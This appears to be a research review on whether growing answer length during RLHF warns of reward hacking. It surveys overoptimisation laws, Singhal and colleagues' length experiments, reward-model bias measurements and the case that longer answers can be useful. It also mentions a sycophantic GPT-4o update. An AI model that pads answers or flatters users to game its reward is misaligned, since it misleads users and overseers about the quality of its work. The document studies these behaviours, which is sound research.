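# Response Length Growth as an Early Warning of Reward Hacking in Training from Human Feedback

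## How training on human preferences can reward longer answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns a raw language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well on those predictions. Models tend to write longer answers as this training goes on. In one recent run, from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), the average answer of the open model Qwen3-8B on a benchmark of hard chat prompts grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers can easily measure answer length at every step of training, so it would be convenient if they could use its growth to detect that a model had begun to exploit its reward, before the quality of its answers fell. But the growth may also be a harmless change of style, or even a useful one.

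### The training pipeline

RLHF starts from a model that has learned to predict the next word over a vast body of text. Developers first train it to imitate good answers to prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the resulting SFT model is the baseline for measuring all later change. Developers then collect preference pairs. The SFT model or another source supplies two answers, y₁ and y₂, to a prompt x, and a rater picks the better one.

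A reward model learns from these choices to give any answer a score, R(x, y). The Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links scores to choices:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(R(x, y₁)) / [exp(R(x, y₁)) + exp(R(x, y₂))]

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include the reasons for those choices, so any feature of the answers that helps predict them can affect the score.

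In the last stage the language model, now called the policy, trains to raise its score. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, give the usual objective:

R(x, y) − λ · KL(policy ‖ SFT model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the SFT model's. Developers estimate it by sampling answers from the policy, dividing each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the SFT model, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers the SFT model would rarely produce. The constant λ sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence. Developers include the penalty because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores are less reliable outside that range.

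Three training methods recur in the literature. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) samples answers, reinforces those that score higher than a separate network predicted, and clips each update to keep it small. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without sampling answers or using a separate reward model. DPO still has an implicit reward function. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) explains that this reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the SFT model's.

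### The hump

The reward model's score is a proxy reward, which stands in for the quality people want. Reference quality is measured outside the training loop by people, a stronger judge, or a reward model that the policy never trains against. Overoptimisation is the stage of training in which proxy reward keeps rising while reference quality falls.

Measuring this with human raters costs a great deal, since each point on the curve needs many comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round the expense with a synthetic set-up. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the raters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies alone, and tracked both scores. The proxy score went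 on climbing. The gold score climbed, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under PPO followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. Early on α dominates and quality rises; the β term grows with distance and eventually wins. A little calculus puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). At e times that distance, or roughly 7.4 times the KL divergence, the whole gain has gone. Larger proxy models had a smaller β and nearly the same α, so their peak came later and stood higher. The formula breaks down close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope, and a gold model is of course not a person. The hump itself looks sturdier than the exact equation. Rafailov and colleagues found it in DPO and two related methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality, and there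 a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well.

The proxy score rises both before and after the gold score peaks, so someone who sees only the proxy cannot tell when the decline has begun. Testing on fresh prompts does not help, because the policy really has become better at earning the proxy reward. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, uses this fact to distinguish overoptimisation from ordinary overfitting. The observer also cannot use the law alone to locate the peak, because fitting α and β requires the missing gold scores. Tracking KL as well helps little. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes reward and KL curves together as giving no signal of the decline until someone runs a separate evaluation.

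Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse nearly anything a user told it. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert, the offline benchmarks had looked good and users in A/B tests had preferred the new version. Expert testers had said that it felt off, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the amount of preference data to derive how far training can safely move a model from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. In their stylised model, the achievable gain grows with the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL budget or (roughly) the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore justify only about 2.3 extra units of KL. The predicted dependence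 on data closely fitted their experiments, but those experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and they again used a gold model as the rater. The result is still some way from being usable to predict when further training in a particular PPO run will start to make answers worse.

### From a slight preference to a direction

Singhal and colleagues report that raters in WebGPT, a dataset of human-rated answers to open-ended questions, preferred the longer of two answers only 55.7% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, that corresponds to a lead of 0.23 points for the longer answer. A reward model that learned only about length, from pairs in which the longer answer had 50 extra tokens, would add 0.0046 points per token. Even if no rater had ever compared a 100-token answer with a 1,000-token one, this model would score the longer answer 4.1 points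 higher, which the formula converts to a 98% chance that a rater would choose it.

The reward model extrapolates a mild preference for the longer of two similar-length answers into a near-certain preference for much longer answers, which nobody has rated. The score also has no maximum in length, so the policy can always increase its reward by adding tokens. Only the KL penalty or a hard limit on output stops this growth, and the length at which it stops depends on λ as well as on the ratings.

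Real reward models also respond to content, and they may not extend the trend in a straight line. In the WebGPT case, PPO still raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230, past the dataset average of 169. The reward model's scores for different answers to the same prompt had an average correlation of 0.72 with length, and Singhal and colleagues attribute nearly all of that run's reward gain to length.

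The growth in length beyond the preference data is easier to see with DPO. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on a dialogue dataset in which preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. The DPO policies wrote answers about twice as long, well outside the usual lengths in the dataset. DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's own answers, but length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in reward on answers from the trained policy. A developer who checked for length bias only on the preference data would therefore have missed it.

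Reward models vary in how strongly they favour length, and the preference can be mild in recent ones. In *PIKA* (2025), the answers a reward model chose were 7.5% longer than those it rejected, and the correlation between length and score was 0.31. The preference can even reverse: on grade-school maths problems, *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model was more accurate when the correct answer was wordy (84%) than when it was concise (50%), whereas a newer model was more accurate when the correct answer was concise (81%) than when it was wordy (56%).

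Responses can also grow longer for reasons other than the ratings, so a rising length curve does not by itself show that the reward model is at fault. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) presents a proof that DPO's loss is sensitive to length, and *R²PO* (2026) attributes some lengthening of wrong answers to the way GRPO spreads penalties over tokens.

### Padding without decline

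Suppose the policy has learned to pad. Two quite different things may be happening to quality, and the literature often runs them together.

Quality may stay flat as answers get longer and the proxy reward rises. This is reward hacking, in the sense of raising the proxy by means that do not raise reference quality, even though quality has not declined. If quality falls as the padding accumulates, the run is overoptimising. The added length may be causing the fall, or another fault may be the cause while length grows alongside it.

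Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both types of failure. In the first, long answers in the data may have been better only because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no more informative, so the proxy overstates the gain even if quality doesn't drop. In the second, longer answers may have been better throughout the range the data covered, but the policy now produces answers outside that range. Gao and colleagues expect this second type, where the proxy stops tracking quality outside its training data, to account for most of the decline in quality after its peak.

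In Park and colleagues' training run on dialogue data, answers seem to have kept getting longer without getting better. Within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data), DPO answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's, and the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer, had peaked. After that, length and KL kept rising, but the win rate did not improve. The judge was GPT-4, which favours long answers, so the flat win rate may hide some decline in quality. Length-controlled win rates are meant to correct for this bias by estimating the result for answers of equal length.

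Definitions of reward hacking differ. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call stylistic exploitation, especially of length, the most common form of reward hacking, but they also cite a formal definition that requires true reward to fall. Padding that leaves quality unchanged would not meet that definition. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, requires only that predicted reward be high without correspondingly high true utility, which covers padding whether quality falls or stays flat. The broader definition suits length better because a length curve can then correctly detect hacking while leaving open whether quality is about to fall.

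### What a leading indicator must do

A measurement can serve as an early warning only if it changes before reference quality falls. *EvalStop* (2026) is a scheduler that halts a training run after several consecutive drops in an outside evaluation. In simulation it wrongly stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs, but it cannot act until the decline has begun.

The change must also come early enough for developers to act. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments with loose KL constraints, quality peaked after about a quarter of the first epoch. If the signal took that long to stand out from noise, developers would lose the best version of the model unless they had kept a copy.

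A useful early warning must also behave differently in runs that go bad and runs that do not. KL divergence rose steadily throughout Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, so it rose before every decline, but it would have risen in much the same way had no decline followed. Response length may have the same defect, given how commonly it grows. It could still be a useful warning if responses lengthened faster in bad runs, or if trouble began past some recognisable point, but showing that requires a comparison with runs that stayed good as responses grew longer.

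Researchers interpret growth in response length in three ways. Some treat it as a warning that the policy is getting reward for a surface feature instead of for better answers. Others consider it harmless or justified, since a longer answer can contain more information and readers may value a fuller style for its own sake. A third group considers it one unreliable symptom among several, because a policy can exploit its reward in ways that have little to do with length. For example, a reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) had learned to overvalue apologies.

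## The case that length growth shows the reward being exploited

Length growth can be a warning even if long answers aren't bad, because the concern is where the reward comes from. Suppose a run's reward rises steeply, but answers of similar length from before and after training score almost the same. Then the policy has mostly learned to write more, and a developer can see the exploitation in the length curve as it happens.

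The strongest evidence for this view still comes from experiments that Singhal and colleagues ran in 2023. Earlier researchers had noticed that answers grew longer but had largely dismissed the growth as a side effect of PPO. Singhal and colleagues measured how much of PPO's apparent success the extra length could explain. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, cites their work as the clearest precedent for an apparent gain in quality that is mostly a gain in length, with the caveat that all the evidence comes from chat models.

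### Three runs and their extra words

The experiments used Llama-7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023. To fit each run on two graphics cards, the researchers trained only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and left the original weights fixed. They used three preference datasets. WebGPT supplied 19,600 comparisons by human raters, and Stack supplied 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on StackExchange, ranked by upvotes. RLCD supplied 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies, which were written by a model and labeled without human judgment. In each pair, the reply written under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" was labeled as the worse one.

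Singhal and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each dataset and ran PPO against it for 150 to 200 steps. On held-out prompts, the average answer more than doubled in length on WebGPT, and grew from 203 to 257 tokens on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Reward rose in all three runs, and so did the win rate over the SFT model according to AlpacaFarm, which simulates human raters with OpenAI's models. The researchers warn that these simulated raters may themselves favour length, so they give more weight to the reward scores.

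The printed sample answers show some of what the extra tokens contained. One WebGPT question asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. The SFT model picked paper cups and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, and explained why a magnet would fail on the other three. Another question asks why adults don't roll out of bed. The SFT model gave a single sentence about muscle memory. The policy gave much the same reason, then added discomfort, safety, personal choice and medical conditions. On Stack, someone wanted to detect an unplugged power cord on Symbian, an old operating system for phones. The SFT model replied with a bare list of links. The policy gave confident instructions for Android instead, and digressed into time units.

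So the extra words were useful in one case, unnecessary in another and misleading in the Symbian case. A few samples can't show which kind was most common, or which kind the reward model was rewarding.

### Splitting the reward gain

To separate length from everything else, Singhal and colleagues introduced the non-length reward gain. One takes answers from the SFT model and from the trained policy, scores them all with the reward model, and sorts them by length into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket b, one subtracts the SFT model's average reward from the policy's. One then averages these differences, giving each bucket a weight equal to its share of all the answers from both models:

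non-length gain = Σ (n_b / N) × (policy's average reward in b − SFT model's average reward in b)

Here n_b is the number of answers in the bucket and N is the total number of answers. Dividing the result by the total reward gain gives the fraction of the gain that remains when comparing answers of similar length.

Consider an invented example with two length buckets. The SFT model writes 80 short answers with an average reward of 0.20 and 20 long ones with an average of 0.80, for an overall average of 0.32. After training, the policy writes 20 short answers averaging 0.25 and 80 long ones averaging 0.85, for an overall average of 0.73. The total gain is 0.41, but the average within each bucket rose by only 0.05. The non-length gain is therefore 0.05, and its ratio to the total gain is 12%. The other 0.36 comes from 60% of answers moving from the short bucket to the long one, where the average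 reward was already 0.60 higher before training.

In the real runs under standard PPO, the share of the reward gain that remained between answers of similar length was 2.0% on WebGPT, 27.2% on RLCD and 53.4% on Stack. On WebGPT, the total reward gain was 0.82, and only 0.02 of it remained between answers of similar length.

The 2.0% figure for WebGPT is weak because it depends on comparing the two models' answers within the same length bucket, and the policy's answers had become so much longer that few shared a bucket with the SFT model's. Singhal and colleagues addressed this by training again with the KL penalty tripled, from 0.04 to 0.12, which kept the policy closer to its starting lengths. The ratios were then 15.1% on WebGPT, 19.1% on RLCD and 56.5% on Stack. The WebGPT ratio comes from small quantities (0.03 out of 0.20), so its exact value is not very reliable, but length still accounts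 for more than four-fifths of the gain on two of the three datasets.

Stack looks healthier partly because the researchers cut off answers at 256 tokens. The trained policy's average was 257, so nearly every answer must have reached the limit. The SFT model's answers were already close to it, which left the policy little room to gain reward by lengthening them. With a looser cap, the length share would probably have been larger. The technical questions may also have given the reward model more to learn besides length, as Singhal and colleagues suggest. The cap matters for monitoring too, because once answers reach the token limit, the length curve stays flat however strongly training favors longer ones.

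The ratio has a more basic problem as a measure of exploitation. If the policy adds a correct and relevant explanation that takes forty tokens, the answer moves up two buckets, and the calculation attributes the gain in reward to length. The ratio shows how much of the reward gain came with longer answers, but it can't show that the reward model rewarded the extra tokens regardless of their content. Singhal and colleagues needed other experiments for that.

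### Paying for tokens alone

In one of them they threw away the learned reward model and ran PPO on a formula that depends only on length:

R*(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

The reward peaks when the answer reaches a target length L and falls off on either side. The target was 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. On WebGPT, a 100-token answer therefore gets a reward of 0.64, a 156-token answer gets 1 and a 230-token answer gets 0.53. The reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is true, relevant or even grammatical, although the KL penalty still kept the policy near the SFT model.

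They also tried the formula without the KL penalty. As a baseline that needed no further training, they drew eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. The table gives the average length and the win rate over ordinary SFT answers.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| PPO, learned reward | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
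| PPO, length-only reward | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of 8 SFT answers | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

A win rate measured on 500 test prompts has a standard error of about two points, so the learned reward and the length-only reward could not be distinguished on any dataset. Training the reward on tens of thousands of preference labels gave no measurable improvement over counting tokens.

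The longest-of-8 baseline tests whether the simulated judge simply picks the longer text. On WebGPT and RLCD, the baseline's answers were longer than those from the length-only policy, yet they won only 48% and 52% of comparisons against ordinary SFT answers. The judge did not favor length alone on those datasets, so training on the length reward must have changed the writing in some other way. On Stack, the baseline won 57% of comparisons, so a preference for longer text could explain all the Stack results.

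Singhal and colleagues guess that the KL penalty discouraged the model from padding its answers. The SFT model would rarely produce repetitive filler, so filler incurs a large penalty, and the model may have reached the target length with a smaller penalty by writing more descriptively. Removing the penalty gave longer answers and lower win rates on WebGPT and RLCD, as expected if they are right, though they did not test the mechanism directly.

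A reward for length alone, applied in moderation, produced answers that the judge preferred. On WebGPT, the improvement came with only 18 extra tokens. Length and quality rose together in that run, so an alarm set to go off at the first sign of length growth would have been wrong.

But length and win rate also rose together in the length-only run, whose reward contained no information about what people value. Seeing both rise is a common reason for not worrying, but it doesn't prove that the reward model has learned those values. On WebGPT, answers reached 230 tokens with the learned reward, almost twice the length reached with the length-only reward, while the win rate was two points higher, a difference that may well be noise.

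### From the ratings to the reward model

Singhal and colleagues then looked for the cause in the reward models. For their main measurement, the reward-length correlation, they sampled eight answers to each prompt, computed the Pearson correlation between the answers' lengths and rewards, and averaged it over prompts. The average was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

Length and score have to be compared within each prompt, because PPO can only make some answers to a given prompt more likely than others. If history questions get both longer answers and higher scores than arithmetic questions, that difference doesn't affect how PPO changes the policy. A correlation pooled over all prompts includes such differences and can be much larger.

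How strongly should a given correlation push a policy towards length? Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use a standard result that allows a rough answer. The policy that exactly maximises reward minus λ times the KL divergence gives each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(R/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Assume that among the SFT model's answers to a prompt, length and reward follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, and that rewards have standard deviation σ. The best policy then has

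total reward gain = σ²/λ

gain at any fixed length = (1 − ρ²) σ²/λ

so the non-length share should be 1 − ρ². Putting in the three measured correlations gives 48% for WebGPT, 70% for Stack and 55% for RLCD. The measured shares under standard PPO were 2%, 53% and 27%.

All three policies depended on length more than this idealised optimum would. Part of the gap may come from assuming a bell curve, or from treating an average correlation as if it held for every prompt. But the gap is in the same direction each time, and Singhal and colleagues were also concerned, on other grounds, that PPO struggled to raise reward without lengthening answers. A policy can lengthen nearly any answer by carrying on, whereas making an answer more accurate takes a different change for every question. If length is easier for training to change, it will account for a larger share of the reward gain than its correlation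 with reward alone would suggest.

The preference data was much less skewed toward length. The rule "pick the longer answer" agreed with the label on 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. The reward models reached 61.5%, 70% and 80% accuracy respectively, so they had all learned something besides length, although on WebGPT they beat the length rule by less than six points.

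To find out how a slight preference for longer answers in the data became a correlation of 0.72, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence on each training pair over five passes through the data, recording it after every pass except the first. They defined confidence as the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score. For most pairs it stayed near zero, so the reward model had barely learned to tell the two answers apart. In most of the pairs with high confidence, the preferred answer was also the longer one. When the reward model was confidently wrong, it had overwhelmingly scored the longer answer higher.

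Those confident errors are the strongest evidence. If the reward model had learned mainly about content, and length was only correlated with it, some of its worst mistakes should have favoured short answers. Instead, the size and direction of its confidence tracked length whether it was right or wrong. A fairly small set of easy pairs, in which length predicted the right label, seems to have shaped the scores for everything else. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, which also had the lowest non-length share.

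Making the reward model bigger did not obviously help. A 13-billion-parameter version was only slightly more accurate.

Singhal and colleagues trained one reward model on judgments of harmlessness, where a short refusal is often the safest reply. Its reward-length correlation was about −0.3, and PPO against it did not lengthen the answers. This supports the view that answers grow longer because the reward favours length. However, the outputs from that run eventually began to look strange, and monitoring for length growth would not have caught the problem.

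### Trying to hold the length down

If the extra length were incidental, it should be possible to suppress it and keep the reward. Singhal and colleagues tried this at several points in the pipeline. They measured each attempt's win rate against standard PPO, where 50% means no difference. The SFT models, before PPO, scored 42% on WebGPT, 42% on Stack and 37% on RLCD.

Tripling the KL penalty, which holds the policy closer to the SFT model, did not always keep answers close to that model's length. It cut WebGPT answers to 120 tokens, with a win rate of 45%, but made little difference on Stack (250 tokens, 45%). On RLCD, answers were 97 tokens long, slightly longer than standard PPO's 94, and the win rate dropped to 43%.

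The researchers tried penalizing length directly by adding a term to the reward that is positive for answers shorter than the SFT average and negative for longer ones, scaled to the typical spread of rewards in a batch. With this term, training on WebGPT and Stack did not raise the reward at all. It worked on RLCD, producing 72-token answers with a 44% win rate. The researchers also tried leaving answers above a length threshold out of the updates, but training then converged only on WebGPT, with 127-token answers and a 48% win rate.

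Perhaps the best evidence of exploitation came from the mildest change, reward scaling, which subtracts a running average from the reward and divides by a running standard deviation. Developers normally use it to keep training stable. With reward scaling, the WebGPT policy wrote 128 tokens on average and won 49% of comparisons with standard PPO. Scaling removed roughly four-fifths of the growth in length with no detectable loss in win rate, though the final reward was 0.30 lower. Standard PPO had therefore gained an additional 0.30 of reward and about 100 tokens per answer while the judge rated its answers no better, which is reward hacking in the broad sense that includes padding.

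The other datasets gave this reading less support. Reward scaling lowered the win rate to 46% on Stack and 41% on RLCD, even though it shortened the Stack answers by only eight tokens. These experiments can't show whether some of the lost reward on these datasets had reflected real quality or whether the judge's own preference for length lowered the win rates.

Every modified version of PPO that converged still produced longer answers than the SFT model and had a lower reward than standard PPO. In the runs for which the researchers plotted reward against length, length was about as dominant as before. Because of these results, they moved on to the data.

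Their simplest change to the data was to balance it by length. If the preferred answer was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they discarded pairs at random until the numbers matched, and they did the same for every other difference in length. On WebGPT this removed the correlation between length and reward (−0.13), but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so balancing the pairs does not guarantee a reward model without a length bias.

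Stack was the exception. The reward model trained on balanced data kept an accuracy of 61.9%, and the correlation between its reward and length was −0.09. The policy trained against it produced answers averaging 148 tokens, 55 fewer than the SFT model it started from. It beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons scored by a simulated judge, even though its answers were over 100 tokens shorter and the judge was suspected of favouring long ones.

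This result strongly supports the alarm view. The Stack preference data contained a better signal, part of which the reward model missed while it learned about length. Someone looking only at Stack's non-length share, which at 53.4% was the highest of the three datasets, might still have called the run acceptable. The exploitation prevented an improvement, so a developer who tracked only whether quality had fallen below its starting point would have seen nothing wrong.

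Another data intervention lowered the correlation between reward and length but did not reliably shorten answers. The researchers added artificial pairs in which the losing answer belonged to a different question, so that the reward model had to account for relevance. Correlations dropped to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD, with no loss of accuracy. On Stack, the resulting policy beat standard PPO 58% of the time at nearly the same length. On WebGPT, it matched standard PPO's quality with 139 tokens. On RLCD, however, answers grew to 112 tokens, longer than under the original reward model, and the win rate fell to 44%.

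Lamparth and colleagues offer a general reason for mismatches like this. How much a reward depends on length is a property of both the reward model and the answers used to measure it, and training moves the policy to other answers, where the dependence may differ. Reviewing 30 published attempts to reduce reward-model biases, they count the 2023 study among five in which true reward fell in some reported setting. They also point out that the balancing results don't show what causes such a fall, because the correction may have either removed useful information or diverted the policy to some other superficial feature that nobody measured.

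### Newer reward models

These results come from 7-billion-parameter models trained with adapters instead of full training, for a few hundred steps at most, with answers of at most 256 tokens. Reward models have improved since, and their developers now know about length bias and often curate their data to reduce it. No one seems to have repeated the bucket calculation that produced the 2%, 53% and 27% on a reward model from 2025 or 2026. Later work measured the correlation between reward and length instead, and found it to be much lower.

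*One Bias After Another* contains the closest replication, which used five reward models, including some of the best available, to score 64 answers per prompt from a small Llama model. On 512 general prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark, the average within-prompt correlation between length and reward was 0.17 for the oldest reward model (DeBERTa), between 0.07 and 0.13 for three Skywork models, and −0.06 for one from the Allen Institute. On grade-school maths problems, the correlation was 0.30 for DeBERTa and between −0.02 and 0.03 for the four newer models. By the 1 − ρ² calculation, length would account for less than 2% of the reward gain at a correlation of 0.13.

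That is less reassuring than it seems, for two reasons. First, the 2023 policies depended on length far more than the same calculation predicts. Second, DeBERTa strongly favours wordy answers when researchers test it on deliberately lengthened ones, yet it still shows only 0.17 on AlpacaEval. The difference between 0.17 and the 0.72 of 2023 therefore probably comes partly from the prompts and the sampled answers, and only partly from better reward models.

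The same five models look worse in pooled figures, which ignore which prompt an answer belongs to. On the AlpacaEval answers, the average size of the correlation was 0.32 when pooled, against 0.10 within prompts. On RewardBench2, a standard test set for reward models, pooled rank correlations ran from 0.27 to 0.61. Pooling mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt, and training can act only on the latter, so these figures don't show that little has changed since 2023.

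Even a reward model that matched human judgment perfectly might show a modest positive correlation between length and reward. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one, and that users sometimes ask for more detail. The view that length growth warns of reward hacking holds only if longer responses get more reward than their added content merits, and the correlation alone doesn't measure that excess.

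*reWordBench* (2025) compares answers obtained with an ordinary reward model to answers obtained with one regularised to score more consistently. To rule out length as the explanation for the regularised model's advantage, the researchers kept only pairs whose lengths differed by three tokens or fewer. The regularised model's answers still won 52% to 58% of the time, depending on the setting. Only 100 to 250 pairs remained in each setting, so the lower end of that range is indistinguishable from a tie. The higher end suggests that a better reward model can produce gains that don't depend on length, which the WebGPT run of 2023 could not show.

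Answers still grow longer with better reward models. In the Qwen3-8B run from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, ordinary GRPO doubled answer length, which climbed throughout training. When the researchers rescaled the reward to account for length, the model's score on the same benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8 while its average answer grew by only seven tokens. They report that ordinary GRPO did no better overall, so its extra thousand or so tokens per answer added little measurable benefit on the benchmark. This waste resembles the WebGPT run, but the large gain at nearly constant length differs from it and means that the model could learn a good deal from the reward besides writing longer answers.

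The central 2023 finding that most of the reward gain came from length is therefore secure only for reward models like those of 2023. Today's evidence better supports a narrower version of the alarm view, in which a policy can still lengthen its answers substantially for reward without making them better, even when the reward model also carries a strong signal about quality. A length curve can't separate wasted growth from useful growth. The bucket calculation would help, and it needs only a few hundred scored answers from the SFT model and as many from the current policy. A developer could repeat it at every checkpoint and look for runs in which length keeps rising while the non-length share of the reward gain shrinks.

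## The case that longer answers are harmless or useful

People who aren't worried by length growth accept that reward rises as answers get longer, but they dispute what a developer can infer from this. They argue that if people like fuller answers, a reward model trained on their choices should score those answers higher, and a policy that learns to write them has learned something people want. They add that some of the growth may come from the training algorithm instead of the reward.

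### What people ask for

Many users seem to want longer answers than they get. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they value in AI answers with the ratings they give. Length carried the most weight in the ratings, although the researchers' survey had never mentioned it. When participants wrote in their own words, 24% asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% asked for a shorter one. Participants who mostly asked for shorter answers in their other conversations also gave length less weight when rating, so people probably differ in how much length they like. The ratings don't show whether participants liked the length itself or what the longer answers contained.

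The right length also depends on the question. Raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human judgments, score verbosity relative to what the prompt requires, so two answers of identical length can get opposite scores. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, sorted their preference data into ten types of task. The better answer was longer in 56% of pairs that involved extracting information from a text, and in 78% of pairs that involved summarising one. Their criteria for summaries put completeness ahead of conciseness, which may explain why the second figure is so high for a task meant to produce short text. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people preferred simple explanations for simple events and wanted complex ones only when the event required them.

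Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, built a reward model around this idea. They call length a "context-specific factor" and argue that earlier attempts to remove length bias made reward models less accurate because they also removed a legitimate preference. Their reward model has three small output layers on top of one language model. One layer gives a quality score q, another gives a length score ℓ, and a third reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

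reward(x, y) = q(x, y) + p(x) · ℓ(x, y)

Training pushes ℓ to correlate with the number of tokens and q not to. The weight p has no separate labels, and training adjusts it so that the total predicts the raters' choices as well as possible.

Bu and colleagues trained this model on WebGPT and compared it with three others: an ordinary reward model, one trained on length-balanced pairs, and ODIN, which learns separate quality and length scores and discards the length score. They ran PPO against each. The SFT model's answers averaged 198 tokens.

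| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors when raters chose the longer answer | Errors when raters chose the shorter answer | Policy's average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19% | 64% | 261 tokens |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44% | 37% | 125 tokens |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45% | 39% | 206 tokens |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30% | 47% | 228 tokens |

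Both older corrections lowered accuracy by three or four points, and the adaptive model recovered the loss. GPT-4o then compared each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward. The adaptive policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, with the rest tied. Its answers were 33 tokens shorter on average, so a bias toward longer answers can't explain its lead. The length-balanced policy, which gave the shortest answers, won 25% and lost 45%. The policy that did best in these comparisons kept about half of the length growth that ordinary PPO produced, as one would expect if only some of the growth was useful.

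However, the published percentages are all consistent with a test of only 100 prompts, and with so few, a lead of 37 to 28 could easily be chance. The gain in accuracy also did not hold with two other base models or on technical questions from StackExchange, where the ordinary reward model was slightly more accurate than the adaptive one. The adaptive model still beat both older corrections in all of these tests.

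Another problem with the claim that questions differ in the length they call for is that Bu and colleagues divide WebGPT into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" examples only by whether the rater chose the longer answer. A careless choice can therefore put a question in either group. Their test on Reddit answers provides better evidence. The link between length and human approval varied across forums on academia, cooking, baking and law, and the adaptive model's dependence on length followed that variation more closely than the ordinary model's or ODIN's.

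Accuracy in all these tests means agreement with raters. If raters sometimes pick the longer answer because it looks thorough, a reward model that ignores length will be less accurate without measuring quality any less well. The argument from accuracy works only if raters had good reasons for preferring the longer answers.

### Length as information

One good reason would be that longer answers contain more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, make this the centre of their account. They propose that the quality a judge perceives depends on a sum:

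quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is how acceptable an answer is regardless of its length, including its correctness, consistency and lack of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of content. Hu and colleagues estimate it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the answer is to someone who knows the question. Repeating a paragraph makes an answer longer but adds almost no entropy.

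To test the split, the researchers had GPT-4 answer the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval benchmark under various instructions and then judge the results against its ordinary answers, so a 50% win rate means no difference. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length, left its information mass unchanged and brought the win rate below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details had about the same information mass as the ordinary ones, and their win rate was also below 50%. Information mass and win rate both rose when the instruction asked for detail and fell when it asked for brevity.

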